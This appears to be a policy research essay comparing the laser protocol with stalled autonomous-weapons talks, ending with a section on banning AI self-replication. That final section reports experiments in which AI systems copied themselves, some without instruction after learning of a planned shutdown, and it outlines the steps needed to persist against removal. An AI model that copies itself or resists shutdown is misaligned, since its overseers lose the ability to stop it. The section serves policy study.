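Turkey joined the consensus but told the meeting that the elements created no new obligations, that the references to human judgement did not require constant direct control of a weapon, and that the group's work should not become the basis of a treaty. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still regarded the result as a solid basis for negotiation. Both could support the report because the experts had left open whether it was a step towards a binding treaty.

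### What 163 states voted for

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and in which every UN member has a vote, approved a draft resolution on autonomous weapons that called on the CCW's members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The ICRC has since cited the resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate.

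In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, almost the same proportions as in the later vote. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW only to complete its set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", so the Assembly strengthened its request within a year without losing much support.

The figure of 163 overstates support for a binding treaty, because an instrument need not be binding. Counts of governments that want binding rules are lower. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty, according to Anews. These are campaigners' counts, though news agencies also reported about a hundred. Even the lowest count includes a majority of the CCW's parties, but the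 CCW does not decide by vote.

### What the main governments want, and why

In a paper of 4 November 2026, the United States called for a non-binding document, because states could revise it as technology and military practice change and apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argues that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision has some force, given how little attention CCW members have paid to the laser protocol since they adopted it. The argument about civilians is weaker as a case against every rule, because a treaty could forbid the systems that endanger civilians and permit those that protect them.

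Russia's view is similar but more hostile to outside supervision. In the UN transcript of September's preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate says that existing law applies fully and that he sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions. He argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He accepts that humans must control them but would let each state decide how. Russia also wants to keep the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto, and calls discussion elsewhere counterproductive.

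Israel voted against the October resolution and opposed binding rules in November. Over the years its diplomats have argued that existing law is adequate and that autonomous systems may comply with it better than soldiers do. Israel, which makes the Harpy, also has an industry to protect.

China's position is less clear. It abstained in October and told the preparatory meeting that it supports the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to everyone. Since 2022 it has distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons, which have the features on its 2018 list, from acceptable ones that stay under human control. This distinction lets China favour a ban in principle while keeping any weapon that people can stop.

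The European Union is not a party to the CCW, but it speaks there and supports the two-tier approach, arguing that people must make decisions about lethal force and remain in control of the weapons they use to comply with the law. Its members disagree on how quickly to seek a treaty. Fourteen of the 27 joined Brazil's statement in September 2025. Poland, which had signed the American draft articles in 2023, and the Netherlands, whose ambassador was chairing the talks, did not.

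On 13 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal, asking the conference to open negotiations on a new protocol, with 25 days of meetings and a draft in 2027. They argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements during negotiations and not in another round of discussion. Austria had already told the preparatory meeting that technology was changing too fast for further delay, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. The United States could answer that ten years of talks had not produced agreement on what to ban. But a deadline and a draft treaty put pressure on governments that open-ended discussion does not, as the four half-days in Vienna had shown.

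News reports of weapons with autonomous functions in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East added urgency to the talks. Anews notes, however, that public information often does not establish how far a human took part in a particular attack. If machines are already selecting targets in those wars, a treaty would come too late to be a preventive ban on all autonomous weapons. It could still be preventive for weapons that target people, if those are not yet common.

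### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended at about 4:45 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Russian objections to the rules forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, and on the last night delegates crowded around Russia's representative to haggle over a few words. One disputed word was "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to have it in the mandate and the conference settled on "develop".

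日本時事新聞 reports that the conference's final document directs the experts to produce an instrument by consensus and leaves the nature of that instrument open. The instrument should set out the principles and requirements of the law of war that apply to autonomous weapons, and how states are to implement them. The group will also consider whether that law needs to be codified or developed further. The group's report must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

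| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Proposal of the seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the members' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft to the members' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Mandate adopted | An instrument of undecided nature | Report to the members' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

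The decision took its deadline from one of the treaty proposals and its number of meeting days from the American proposal. It left open the main question of whether the rules will be binding. Rain Liivoja, a specialist in the law of war who followed the talks, called it a decision that nobody wanted and everybody could grudgingly live with. It is still a modest advance on the 2023 mandate, because the experts now have to write an instrument, whereas before they could only collect elements for one. The conference also formally endorsed the September elements, so the experts do not have to start again on the definition.

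Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, expected the work to clarify which weapons the law of war can prohibit and which it can only regulate. Stop Killer Robots described the text as watered down and complained that observers had been shut out of many discussions. Brazil's ambassador described the difficulty by saying that some countries had the power and others the majority.

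Disagreement over the definition can no longer explain much of the deadlock, because every member had accepted a working definition by September and the conference still would not open treaty negotiations in November.

The experts will next meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Because they too decide by consensus, the states that rejected the word "negotiate" can also block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. Stop Killer Robots has suggested starting negotiations in the General Assembly instead, where no state has a veto. The Assembly could adopt a treaty without Russia or the United States, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined.

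## Why lasers were banned and autonomous weapons were not

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School sent the CCW's delegates *Precedent for Preemption*, the fullest argument for using the laser ban as a model. They asked governments to agree on a negotiating mandate in December 2016 and to finish a ban on fully autonomous weapons within a year or two. Almost ten years after that deadline, governments would still accept only a mandate without the word "negotiate" in it. Researchers have offered several explanations for why lasers were banned and autonomous weapons were not, and some earlier bans, dating back to 1899, can be used to test them.

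### Five parallels

Human Rights Watch argued that critics of autonomous weapons had the same five concerns as critics of blinding lasers. One concerned the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience. Speakers at the ICRC's expert meetings had called weapons designed to blind socially unacceptable, and many people find it just as disturbing that a machine might decide whom to kill.

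Another concern was that autonomous weapons might fail to tell civilians from fighters, or to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Several governments in Vienna had also presented the laser ban as a protection for civilians. Switzerland argued that "Nobody had ever lost a war by remaining human" and wanted humanitarian motives to prevail over military ones.

The memorandum also predicted that both weapons would spread. The ICRC told the Vienna conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Its experts had estimated in 1991 that rich countries would have such weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch thinks the prospect of their spread helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers. In an open letter in July 2015, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers similarly warned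 that autonomous weapons needed no rare materials and would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

The two remaining parallels concern the law and technology. In 1995 India thought existing law prohibited blinding lasers and Argentina thought no treaty covered them, but both wanted a protocol. Governments also wanted to protect useful lasers. Japan asked for no limits on lasers used for guidance and measurement. The United States said it would join the consensus if the protocol did not restrict lasers for "targeting, range-finding or countering optical or electro-optical devices". The protocol met these conditions, and Human Rights Watch argues that a ban on autonomous weapons could similarly leave self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones unrestricted.

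The parallels mostly show that people gave similar reasons in both debates, and conference speeches are weak evidence of why governments agreed to something. The American statement is more informative because the United States set a condition in it, and the negotiators wrote the protocol to meet that condition. An equivalent condition for autonomous weapons would have to protect the Phalanx, the Harpy and any weapons the armed forces hope to build next.

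Human Rights Watch acknowledged that blinding lasers are one type of weapon, while autonomous weapons are a broad class. It also wrote that lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas autonomous weapons could transform it, and concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons was "even more pressing". This is a good argument that a ban would do more good, but it does not make governments more likely to agree to one, because armies have more to lose by giving up a weapon that transforms war.

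### Crootof's twelve factors

Crootof made this objection the same month. She had studied past weapons bans and identified eight characteristics that successful ones shared. Another legal scholar, Sean Watts, had found seven factors that made a weapon easier to regulate, and Crootof combined the two lists into twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed.

- **Usefulness:** the weapon is ineffective, other means can achieve a similar military objective, it is unlikely to disrupt society or the military balance, and armed forces have not yet integrated it.
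- **Familiarity:** the weapon resembles others whose effects people understand, and states have regulated it or something similar before.
- **Harm:** the weapon causes superfluous injury, it is inherently indiscriminate, and it is notorious enough to provoke a public campaign.
- **Politics and drafting:** enough states are committed to regulation, the ban is clear and narrow, and others can identify violations.

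Crootof concluded that civil society's engagement was the only factor that favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The others were irrelevant or inconclusive, or suggested that states would resist a ban. Armed forces already used such weapons, which could work where a person would not survive or could not react in time. The weapons mostly deliver ordinary munitions, so they need not cause worse wounds, and soldiers can use them in ways that spare civilians. Outsiders would also struggle to prove a violation, because they cannot see whether a person or a machine chose the target.

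The laser did much better than autonomous weapons on Crootof's list of twelve factors that help a weapons ban succeed. Governments understood what the laser did and what they were giving up, and they could use dazzlers for many of the same purposes. Crootof called it "morally bizarre" that states may kill with a laser but not blind with one, though she thought the twelve factors explained why they had agreed to this. She thought autonomous weapons had more in common with submarines and with crossbows, which medieval popes forbade to little effect.

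Counting the factors exaggerates the case against a ban because they overlap. An effective weapon is also likely to be in service already, to disrupt the military balance and to have no good substitute. Crootof and Watts derived their factors from past bans, so a good fit with the laser ban, one of the best-known cases, does not strongly confirm them. The laser also did not satisfy every factor, since it was not indiscriminate, no earlier treaty had dealt specifically with laser weapons, and a test based on a weapon's purpose makes some violations hard to prove.

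Still, eleven years after Crootof's prediction, no ban exists. This counts in her favour, although it was fairly safe to predict that a body that needs consensus would fail to agree. She did expect governments to regulate some weapons they would not prohibit, as they had with nuclear weapons, and suggested a new framework convention with protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

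### A function with no characteristic injury

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and autonomous weapons. They thought the campaign against autonomous weapons copied the earlier two too closely, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, in varying degrees, rather than a type of weapon. An operator might fly a drone by remote control and later let the same drone choose its own targets. A treaty can require armies to destroy their mines, but it is harder to specify which drones they must destroy when a banned drone may differ from a permitted one only by a software setting.

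The injuries differ too. Campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost limbs to mines, and most people can imagine going blind, but an autonomous weapon kills with the same bullets and explosives as other weapons. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), a UN report found that drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Semi-autonomous drones carried out some of those strikes, but the victims' wounds would not show which ones, so campaigners cannot easily identify the people whom autonomy has harmed.

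Rosert and Sauer also found the legal argument against autonomous weapons weaker than the arguments against blinding lasers and mines. Campaigners against lasers relied on the rule against unnecessary suffering, and campaigners against mines on the rule against indiscriminate weapons. Autonomous weapons do not necessarily break either rule. If better sensors eventually made them more accurate than soldiers, an argument based on their mistakes would fail. Autonomous weapons do conflict with the principle that people must keep meaningful control over weapons, but no treaty had made that principle binding.

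The article therefore recommended three changes. Campaigners should argue that letting machines decide whom to kill violates human dignity, a problem that better sensors would not fix. They should ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. They should also press the CCW to decide by majority vote.

Some of this has happened since. The September 2026 elements define the weapons by their function and require human judgement and control. Support has probably grown too. Rosert and Sauer counted 30 CCW members in favour of a ban in 2020. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in November 2026, and about a dozen against. The increase is smaller than it looks because the two counts measure different things. The main opponents have not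 changed their position, which suggests that the campaign's strategy was not the main obstacle. The CCW has not tried majority voting, which would have changed the result most directly.

### When states want arms control, and when it works

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, survey attempts to control weapons since antiquity. They count an agreement as successful only if it restrains what states do, and they argue that success depends on whether arms control is both desirable and feasible.

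"Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control" says the desirability of arms control depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness", meaning cruel injuries, danger to civilians or a threat to stability. It argues that military value matters most. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else gives the same advantage. Chemical weapons are also useful, since they force enemy troops to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot straight. Most states have still given them up, partly because the enemy could respond with chemical weapons too.

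Feasibility depends on four conditions:

- States know clearly what they have agreed not to do.
- They are able to keep to the agreement in practice.
- They can check whether others are complying.
- The agreement does not need too many states to succeed.

A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify because a guided missile with new software can look the same as one without it. Even if a country let inspectors examine the code, it could install a different version after they left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting something visible instead, for example by banning all small armed drones whatever their software. Such a proxy threshold would make verification easier, but armies would also lose the remotely piloted drones that both sides in Ukraine depend on.

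The laser protocol has no inspections either, so a lack of verification alone cannot explain why only lasers were banned. But a blinding laser leaves evidence in its victims' eyes, while an autonomous attack would leave no comparable evidence.

Scharre and Lamberth believe blinding lasers would "undoubtedly" have been useful in war, which would make the ban a real sacrifice and a greater achievement than giving up a weapon not worth having. They give little evidence for this, and the American armed forces had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on tactical lasers without finding much use for them. They also say the ban succeeded partly because it was too narrow to limit armies much. If so, its narrow wording helped mainly because armies had to give up little.

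The table compares the three weapons on the factors that these authors consider most important.

| Factor | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Anti-personnel mines, 1995–97 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a ban must define | A weapon designed to blind permanently | A mine that a person sets off | A function that many weapons can have |
| Military value | Low | Real but disputed | High and probably rising |
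| Substitutes | Dazzlers, ordinary weapons | Anti-vehicle mines, other defences | Remote control, except where speed or jamming prevents it |
| In service? | Prototypes and small orders | In arsenals worldwide | Some types for decades |
| Characteristic injury | Blindness | Loss of limbs | None |
| Main legal objection | Unnecessary suffering | Indiscriminate harm | Loss of human control, not yet a treaty rule |
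| Major powers opposed | None by the final session | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia |
| Result | Ban on use and transfer in the CCW | Restrictions in the CCW, then a full ban outside it | Two more years of work in the CCW |

Autonomous weapons are weaker candidates for a ban than lasers on almost every row of the table, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered. Mines are a better comparison because they were easy to define but useful to armies. Three agreements from 1899 also help because the same governments made them at the same conference.

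### Three declarations from 1899

At the 1899 Hague peace conference, governments adopted separate declarations against expanding bullets, projectiles that spread poison gas, and weapons dropped from balloons. All three were narrow, easy to understand, and to some degree preventive. If narrow wording were enough to make a ban succeed, the three declarations should have had similar results.

The gas declaration covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry about 170 tons of gas towards the French and British lines. Scharre and Lamberth put the number of French troops killed or injured at 6,000. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that it had not used projectiles.

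Germany was willing to fire gas shells before it turned to gas cylinders, which fell outside the text of the ban and are the usual example of a loophole defeating a weapons ban. It fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops in October 1914 and 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian troops in January 1915, both with little effect. Germany could have argued that some of these shells also had another purpose, since the ban covered only shells whose "sole object" was to spread gas, but this would only have been another excuse.

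Within months the British were releasing chlorine from cylinders too. The wind blew some of it back over their own trenches, and both sides soon turned to artillery. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that they had fired 66 million gas shells by the end of the war, even though the declaration had banned such shells. A declaration without the loophole might have delayed the attack at Ypres or made it more embarrassing, but it would probably not have prevented gas warfare. Both armies were stuck in trenches and hoped gas would break the deadlock, and Germany feared that France would use it first.

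In 1925 governments agreed on a protocol that covered "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" however delivered. The major powers entered the Second World War with large stocks of gas but hardly used it against each other in battle. The better wording may have helped, because "no gas" is a simple rule and each side can see whether the other is keeping it. Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless treat the wording as secondary. By then generals knew that gas rarely decided battles and that the enemy would retaliate. The wording was the same when Japan used gas against China, which had no chemical weapons to retaliate with.

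The balloon declaration had no comparable loophole. It covered projectiles and explosives launched from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", which would include aeroplanes. Governments limited it to five years because nobody knew what balloons might be able to do. By the time they renewed it in 1907, airships and aeroplanes were flying, and Germany, France and Russia did not sign. A clearer definition of a balloon would not have kept the powers in the agreement. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure of the early rules on air attack to how armed forces came to use aircraft. Defending against bombers proved largely futile, and rules that allowed only some bombing were hard to keep in wartime. In the first weeks of the First World War, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians, and the other powers were soon bombing cities too.

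The declaration against expanding bullets has largely held among armies, even though police forces use such bullets. Armies lost little by giving them up.

An earlier agreement supports the same conclusion. In 1868 governments banned exploding and inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. That weight limit is now obsolete, because armies routinely fire tracer rounds and small explosive shells that break it. But they have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a person's body, which the governments had wanted to prevent.

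These cases are few, and war or public opinion could account for some of the differences between them. But they suggest that clear wording is not enough when a weapon offers a large advantage, and that a poorly worded ban can still work if armies can do without the weapon.

Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on clarity. They point out that complete bans on a weapon have generally done better than rules permitting it only in some circumstances, such as the CCW's original protocol on mines. That is true of their cases, but it does not show that completeness caused the success, because governments tend to accept complete bans on weapons they can spare and insist on exceptions for weapons they want to keep.

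### Mines in two forums

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near, so it is much easier to define than an autonomous weapon. Governments had a workable definition by May 1996, when the CCW's members adopted their stricter mine protocol. The definition covered mines "primarily designed" to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. The protocol restricted where and how armies could use mines and required some to deactivate themselves, but it did not ban anti-personnel mines. According to Scharre and Lamberth, only 14 states had supported a ban when the CCW's review conference took up mines in 1995.

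In October 1996, 75 states met in Ottawa to look for another way to ban anti-personnel mines, and Canada invited them to return within about a year to sign a treaty. According to Rosert and Sauer, the new talks allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, and only states that supported a ban could vote. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty that banned using, producing, stockpiling and transferring the mines.

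The treaty used nearly the same definition as the CCW protocol, but it dropped the word "primarily" and exempted anti-vehicle mines, even those with devices that explode when somebody tampers with them. The better definition closed a gap, but it does not explain how governments went from restrictions to a ban in nineteen months. They had changed the forum and the voting rules, and a campaign of more than a thousand organisations had persuaded many of them to support a ban.

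Mines also show that states can ban a weapon of some military value, though the evidence on that value is mixed. Rosert and Sauer cite studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Scharre and Lamberth think mines have clear military value, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Most of the countries that joined had probably believed they would never need mines. A few decided to leave when they stopped believing this, even though the treaty's definitions had stayed the same.

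The treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, shows how governments fit definitions to the weapons they want to keep. The ban is worded as absolute, but the treaty's definition of a cluster munition excludes weapons that contain fewer than ten bombs and meet four other conditions. Australia made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions.

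The narrow wording that the Pentagon took to Vienna helped the United States agree to the ban on blinding lasers, but it also resulted from a decision the United States had largely made already.

### An agreed definition and no mandate

The events of 2026 are the best test of whether definitions were the main obstacle to a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2015 Crootof listed the unclear scope of a ban among the problems. By September 2026 the experts had agreed on a working definition, but in November there was still no binding mandate.

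Governments may have found the definition easy to accept because it committed them to nothing. Some would probably reopen it if a treaty based a ban on it. Governments also have not agreed on which of the weapons it covers should be illegal. The September definition therefore removed one reason for delay but did not settle everything a treaty would have to define.

A better definition, however, would not answer the main American objections. Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, a Bulgarian report based on Newsweek's, summarises the working paper that the United States submitted on 4 November. In that paper, Washington argued that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be indiscriminate or excessively injurious, that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it, and that holding back responsible innovation would work against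 the CCW's humanitarian aims.

If the September elements only restate existing law, making them binding should place little extra burden on governments, and the dispute is over how far they want to commit themselves. Governments that refuse may expect a treaty to grow stricter later, or to expose their soldiers to prosecution, as Britain and the United States feared in 1995. They may also refuse for the reason the United States gives, that non-binding rules are easier to update.

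The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is also fairly narrow. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for something similar shortly before the November conference. Such a ban would leave the Phalanx and the Harpy legal, much as the laser protocol left rangefinders legal. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as a weapon that attacks vehicles with people inside, but the laser protocol's phrase "specifically designed" to blind was not precise either. If the lack of a narrow rule had been the problem, the main opponents should have supported this proposal, and they have not.

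### Four explanations

The evidence favours military value, rather than difficulty of definition, as the main reason blinding lasers were banned and autonomous weapons were not. The choices of a few powers are the second most important factor, because the CCW's consensus rule lets a single government block an agreement. A lack of substitutes matters mostly because it makes some weapons more valuable.

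Autonomous weapons are harder to define than lasers or mines. This has delayed the talks by years and given governments that did not want a treaty a respectable reason to stall. Narrow wording was necessary for the laser ban, because there would have been no consensus in Vienna without an exemption for ordinary lasers. But a clear definition is not enough to secure a ban. Governments easily defined balloons and anti-personnel mines, yet they did not keep the 1899 ban on balloons, and in 1996 they failed to agree on a mine ban in the forum where they first tried.

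Scharre and Lamberth give one good reason to think wording matters more for preventive bans than for others. Nobody can predict the technical details of a new weapon, so they advise drafters to describe its intended effect, as the laser protocol does. This is probably the right way to keep a ban from becoming obsolete, but it is less useful for judging whether governments will agree to one.

An explanation based on military value fits most of the cases. States gave up expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which they did not much need, and ignored or abandoned rules on gas and air attack when they thought gas or bombing would help them win. The explanation also fits the renewed restraint on gas in the Second World War, since generals had learned that gas achieved little against an enemy who had it too. Mines fit less well because many countries gave up mines they had in stock, though the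 countries that relied on them most did not join the ban.

The war in Ukraine has given armies direct evidence that autonomy is useful. Mother Jones reports that many drones there have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. Such a drone can finish its attack even if jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. If the pilot has already picked the target, the September definition would probably exclude the drone, but enabling it to pick its own target would mostly require a software change.

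Sources disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes Amnesty International on growing reports that armies are already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. The disagreement is partly over what counts as fully autonomous. Rosert and Sauer include the Harpy, which has been in service for decades. In 1995 the evidence about lasers came from prototypes that soldiers found heavy and of limited use, so the Pentagon had much less reason to resist a ban.

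A soldier without a blinding laser could use a dazzler or a rifle. The usual substitute for an autonomous weapon is a remotely controlled one, which works well when the communication link is secure and there is time to think, but badly against jamming or a missile that will hit in six seconds. Better links could change this. In Ukraine both sides fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot cut off and which leave the pilot in control. These drones are only a partial substitute, because the cable limits their range and one pilot can still fly only one at a time. If such systems improved, armies would lose less from a ban on autonomous weapons, and their opposition should weaken if military value explains why lasers were banned and autonomous weapons were not.

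The outcomes differed partly because of the choices of a few powers. In early 1995 only the United States opposed a laser protocol, and it changed its mind before the conference. By late 2026 about a dozen governments opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) describes both countries as major arms producers. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, says that campaigners blamed mainly Russia for the obstruction and that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop AI weapons. Russia could also act alone. According to IBTimes UK, it held up the agenda on the opening day in November by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported it.

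Military value largely, but not entirely, explains these choices. Without the campaign of 1995, the US Army might have gone ahead with its rifle-mounted laser. The United States would then have had a weapon to defend in Vienna, and its objection alone could have stopped the protocol. The weapon's low value made the ban easier to accept, but a few officials and members of Congress still had to act in time. No government with a large autonomous weapons programme has yet faced, or at least given way to, comparable pressure at home.

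The CCW's voting rule also matters, because it lets objectors block a treaty. Governments that wanted to ban landmines adopted a treaty without the objectors. Support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons is already wider than support for a mine ban was in 1996, so its supporters could probably adopt a treaty outside the CCW too. Rosert and Sauer thought in 2020 that it was too early to do this, because no influential state was leading the effort and too few Western countries supported it. Seven states did make a joint proposal in November 2026, but they took it to the CCW, where Russia and the United States could block it.

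## Autonomous replication by AI systems as a candidate for a ban

If states mostly give up weapons they can do without, autonomous replication should be easy to ban. Armies want weapons that choose their own targets, but hardly anyone wants an AI system that copies itself to other people's computers and keeps running when its owners try to stop it. Scientists from China and the West have asked for a red line against it, and ministers from 27 countries have named it a possible source of severe risk. Wording the ban would be harder, because an AI system needs much the same skills to replicate as to run a company's servers. A rule against having those skills could outlaw products that businesses already pay for.

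### What a system would have to do

To replicate, an AI system would first have to obtain its model's weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. A model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 7 gigabytes compressed, and runs on a good home computer. The weights of most leading commercial models stay on their developers' servers, so a system built on one of those would have to steal them. Copying only the agent, the program through which a model issues commands to a computer, would not be enough. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a copy that still relied on a model on OpenAI's servers would stop working when OpenAI switched the model off.

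The system would also need a computer for the copy. It might already have access to one, rent one or break into one. Then it would have to install the right software, load the weights and start the agent. Keeping the copy running takes longer and includes paying for rented machines, repairing faults and finding a new computer when an owner finds and deletes the copy. A copy that lasts an hour is a security incident, but a system that can replace its copies faster than people remove them is a larger worry.

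Replicating without authorisation takes an AI system no extra skill. Technicians copy models between computers every day, and the steps are the same whether or not anyone approved them. The relevant permissions are those of the person responsible for the AI system and the owner of the computer that receives the copy. A criminal can authorise his own program to spread, but he cannot authorise it to enter other people's computers. Conversely, a company's agent might copy itself to another of the company's servers without any employee's approval. A rule that mentions only "human authorisation" might not cover the criminal, so a careful drafter would require both permissions.

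### How scientists, ministers and campaigners worded it

In March 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Safe AI Forum, a Western non-profit project, and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the meeting, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed a red line against any system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Because the wording requires assistance as well as approval, a system that asked permission and then did all the copying alone would apparently cross the line. The scientists also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof,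 through testing or even mathematical demonstration.

Two months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from a system's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". They prohibited nothing, but planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France in February 2025. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

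The third text comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The call asks governments to agree on red lines. Its organisers' examples include a ban on developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", but they say the campaign endorses no specific line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

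The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* suggests a simpler version, that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". It too presents this as an example and does not advocate making it law. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who also signed the call, was one of the researchers who wrote it.

| Text | What it covers | What has to lack approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
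| IDAIS | Systems able to copy or improve themselves | The ability | Scientists' proposal |
| AI Seoul Summit | Capability or propensity to evade oversight, including by replication | The act | Ministers' non-binding statement |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Developing or deploying systems capable of replication | The ability | Example, not endorsed |
| World Economic Forum | Creating copies | The act | Example, not endorsed |

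The third column makes the biggest practical difference, because a system that can copy itself when an engineer asks can usually also do so without permission, unless a lock or a missing password stops it. Read literally, the scientists' and campaigners' wordings therefore cover nearly every system that can copy itself. A more generous reading would treat the lock as part of the system, so the same model would be legal with a lock and illegal without one. That reading would work for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but not for a developer who publishes the weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove the lock.

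### What researchers have measured

Pan and Dai's group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could replicate from start to finish. They built 32 systems, each combining an openly available language model with the same agent program. The models had between 1.7 billion and 123 billion weights and came from companies such as Meta, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. The researchers told each system to replicate but not how, and gave it ten attempts, resetting the computers each time. The system had to gain access to a simulated computer on a server the researchers controlled, transfer the necessary files to it, and start the model and the agent program there. An attempt succeeded if the copy ran separately from the original and answered messages.

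Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded in replicating themselves. Larger models succeeded more often, from 10 percent of the time for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 percent for one with 123 billion. Only models that scored above a certain level on a general test of ability succeeded, which suggests that replication depends more on general competence than on any special skill.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. A system that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten attempts about 11 percent of the time, so some of the other 21 systems may be able to replicate occasionally.

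The experiment mainly tested whether a system could start a copy of itself. The weights were available, the researchers supplied the target computer, and the copy had to answer messages but did not have to survive for weeks while people tried to remove it. The researchers had also authorised the copying by asking for it. They then tried harder situations. In some, the target computer lacked software and storage, and in others, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down. Pan and colleagues report successful runs in each, including some in which the system copied itself without an explicit instruction. Those runs come closer to the feared behaviour, but the researchers had set up the scenarios to elicit it.

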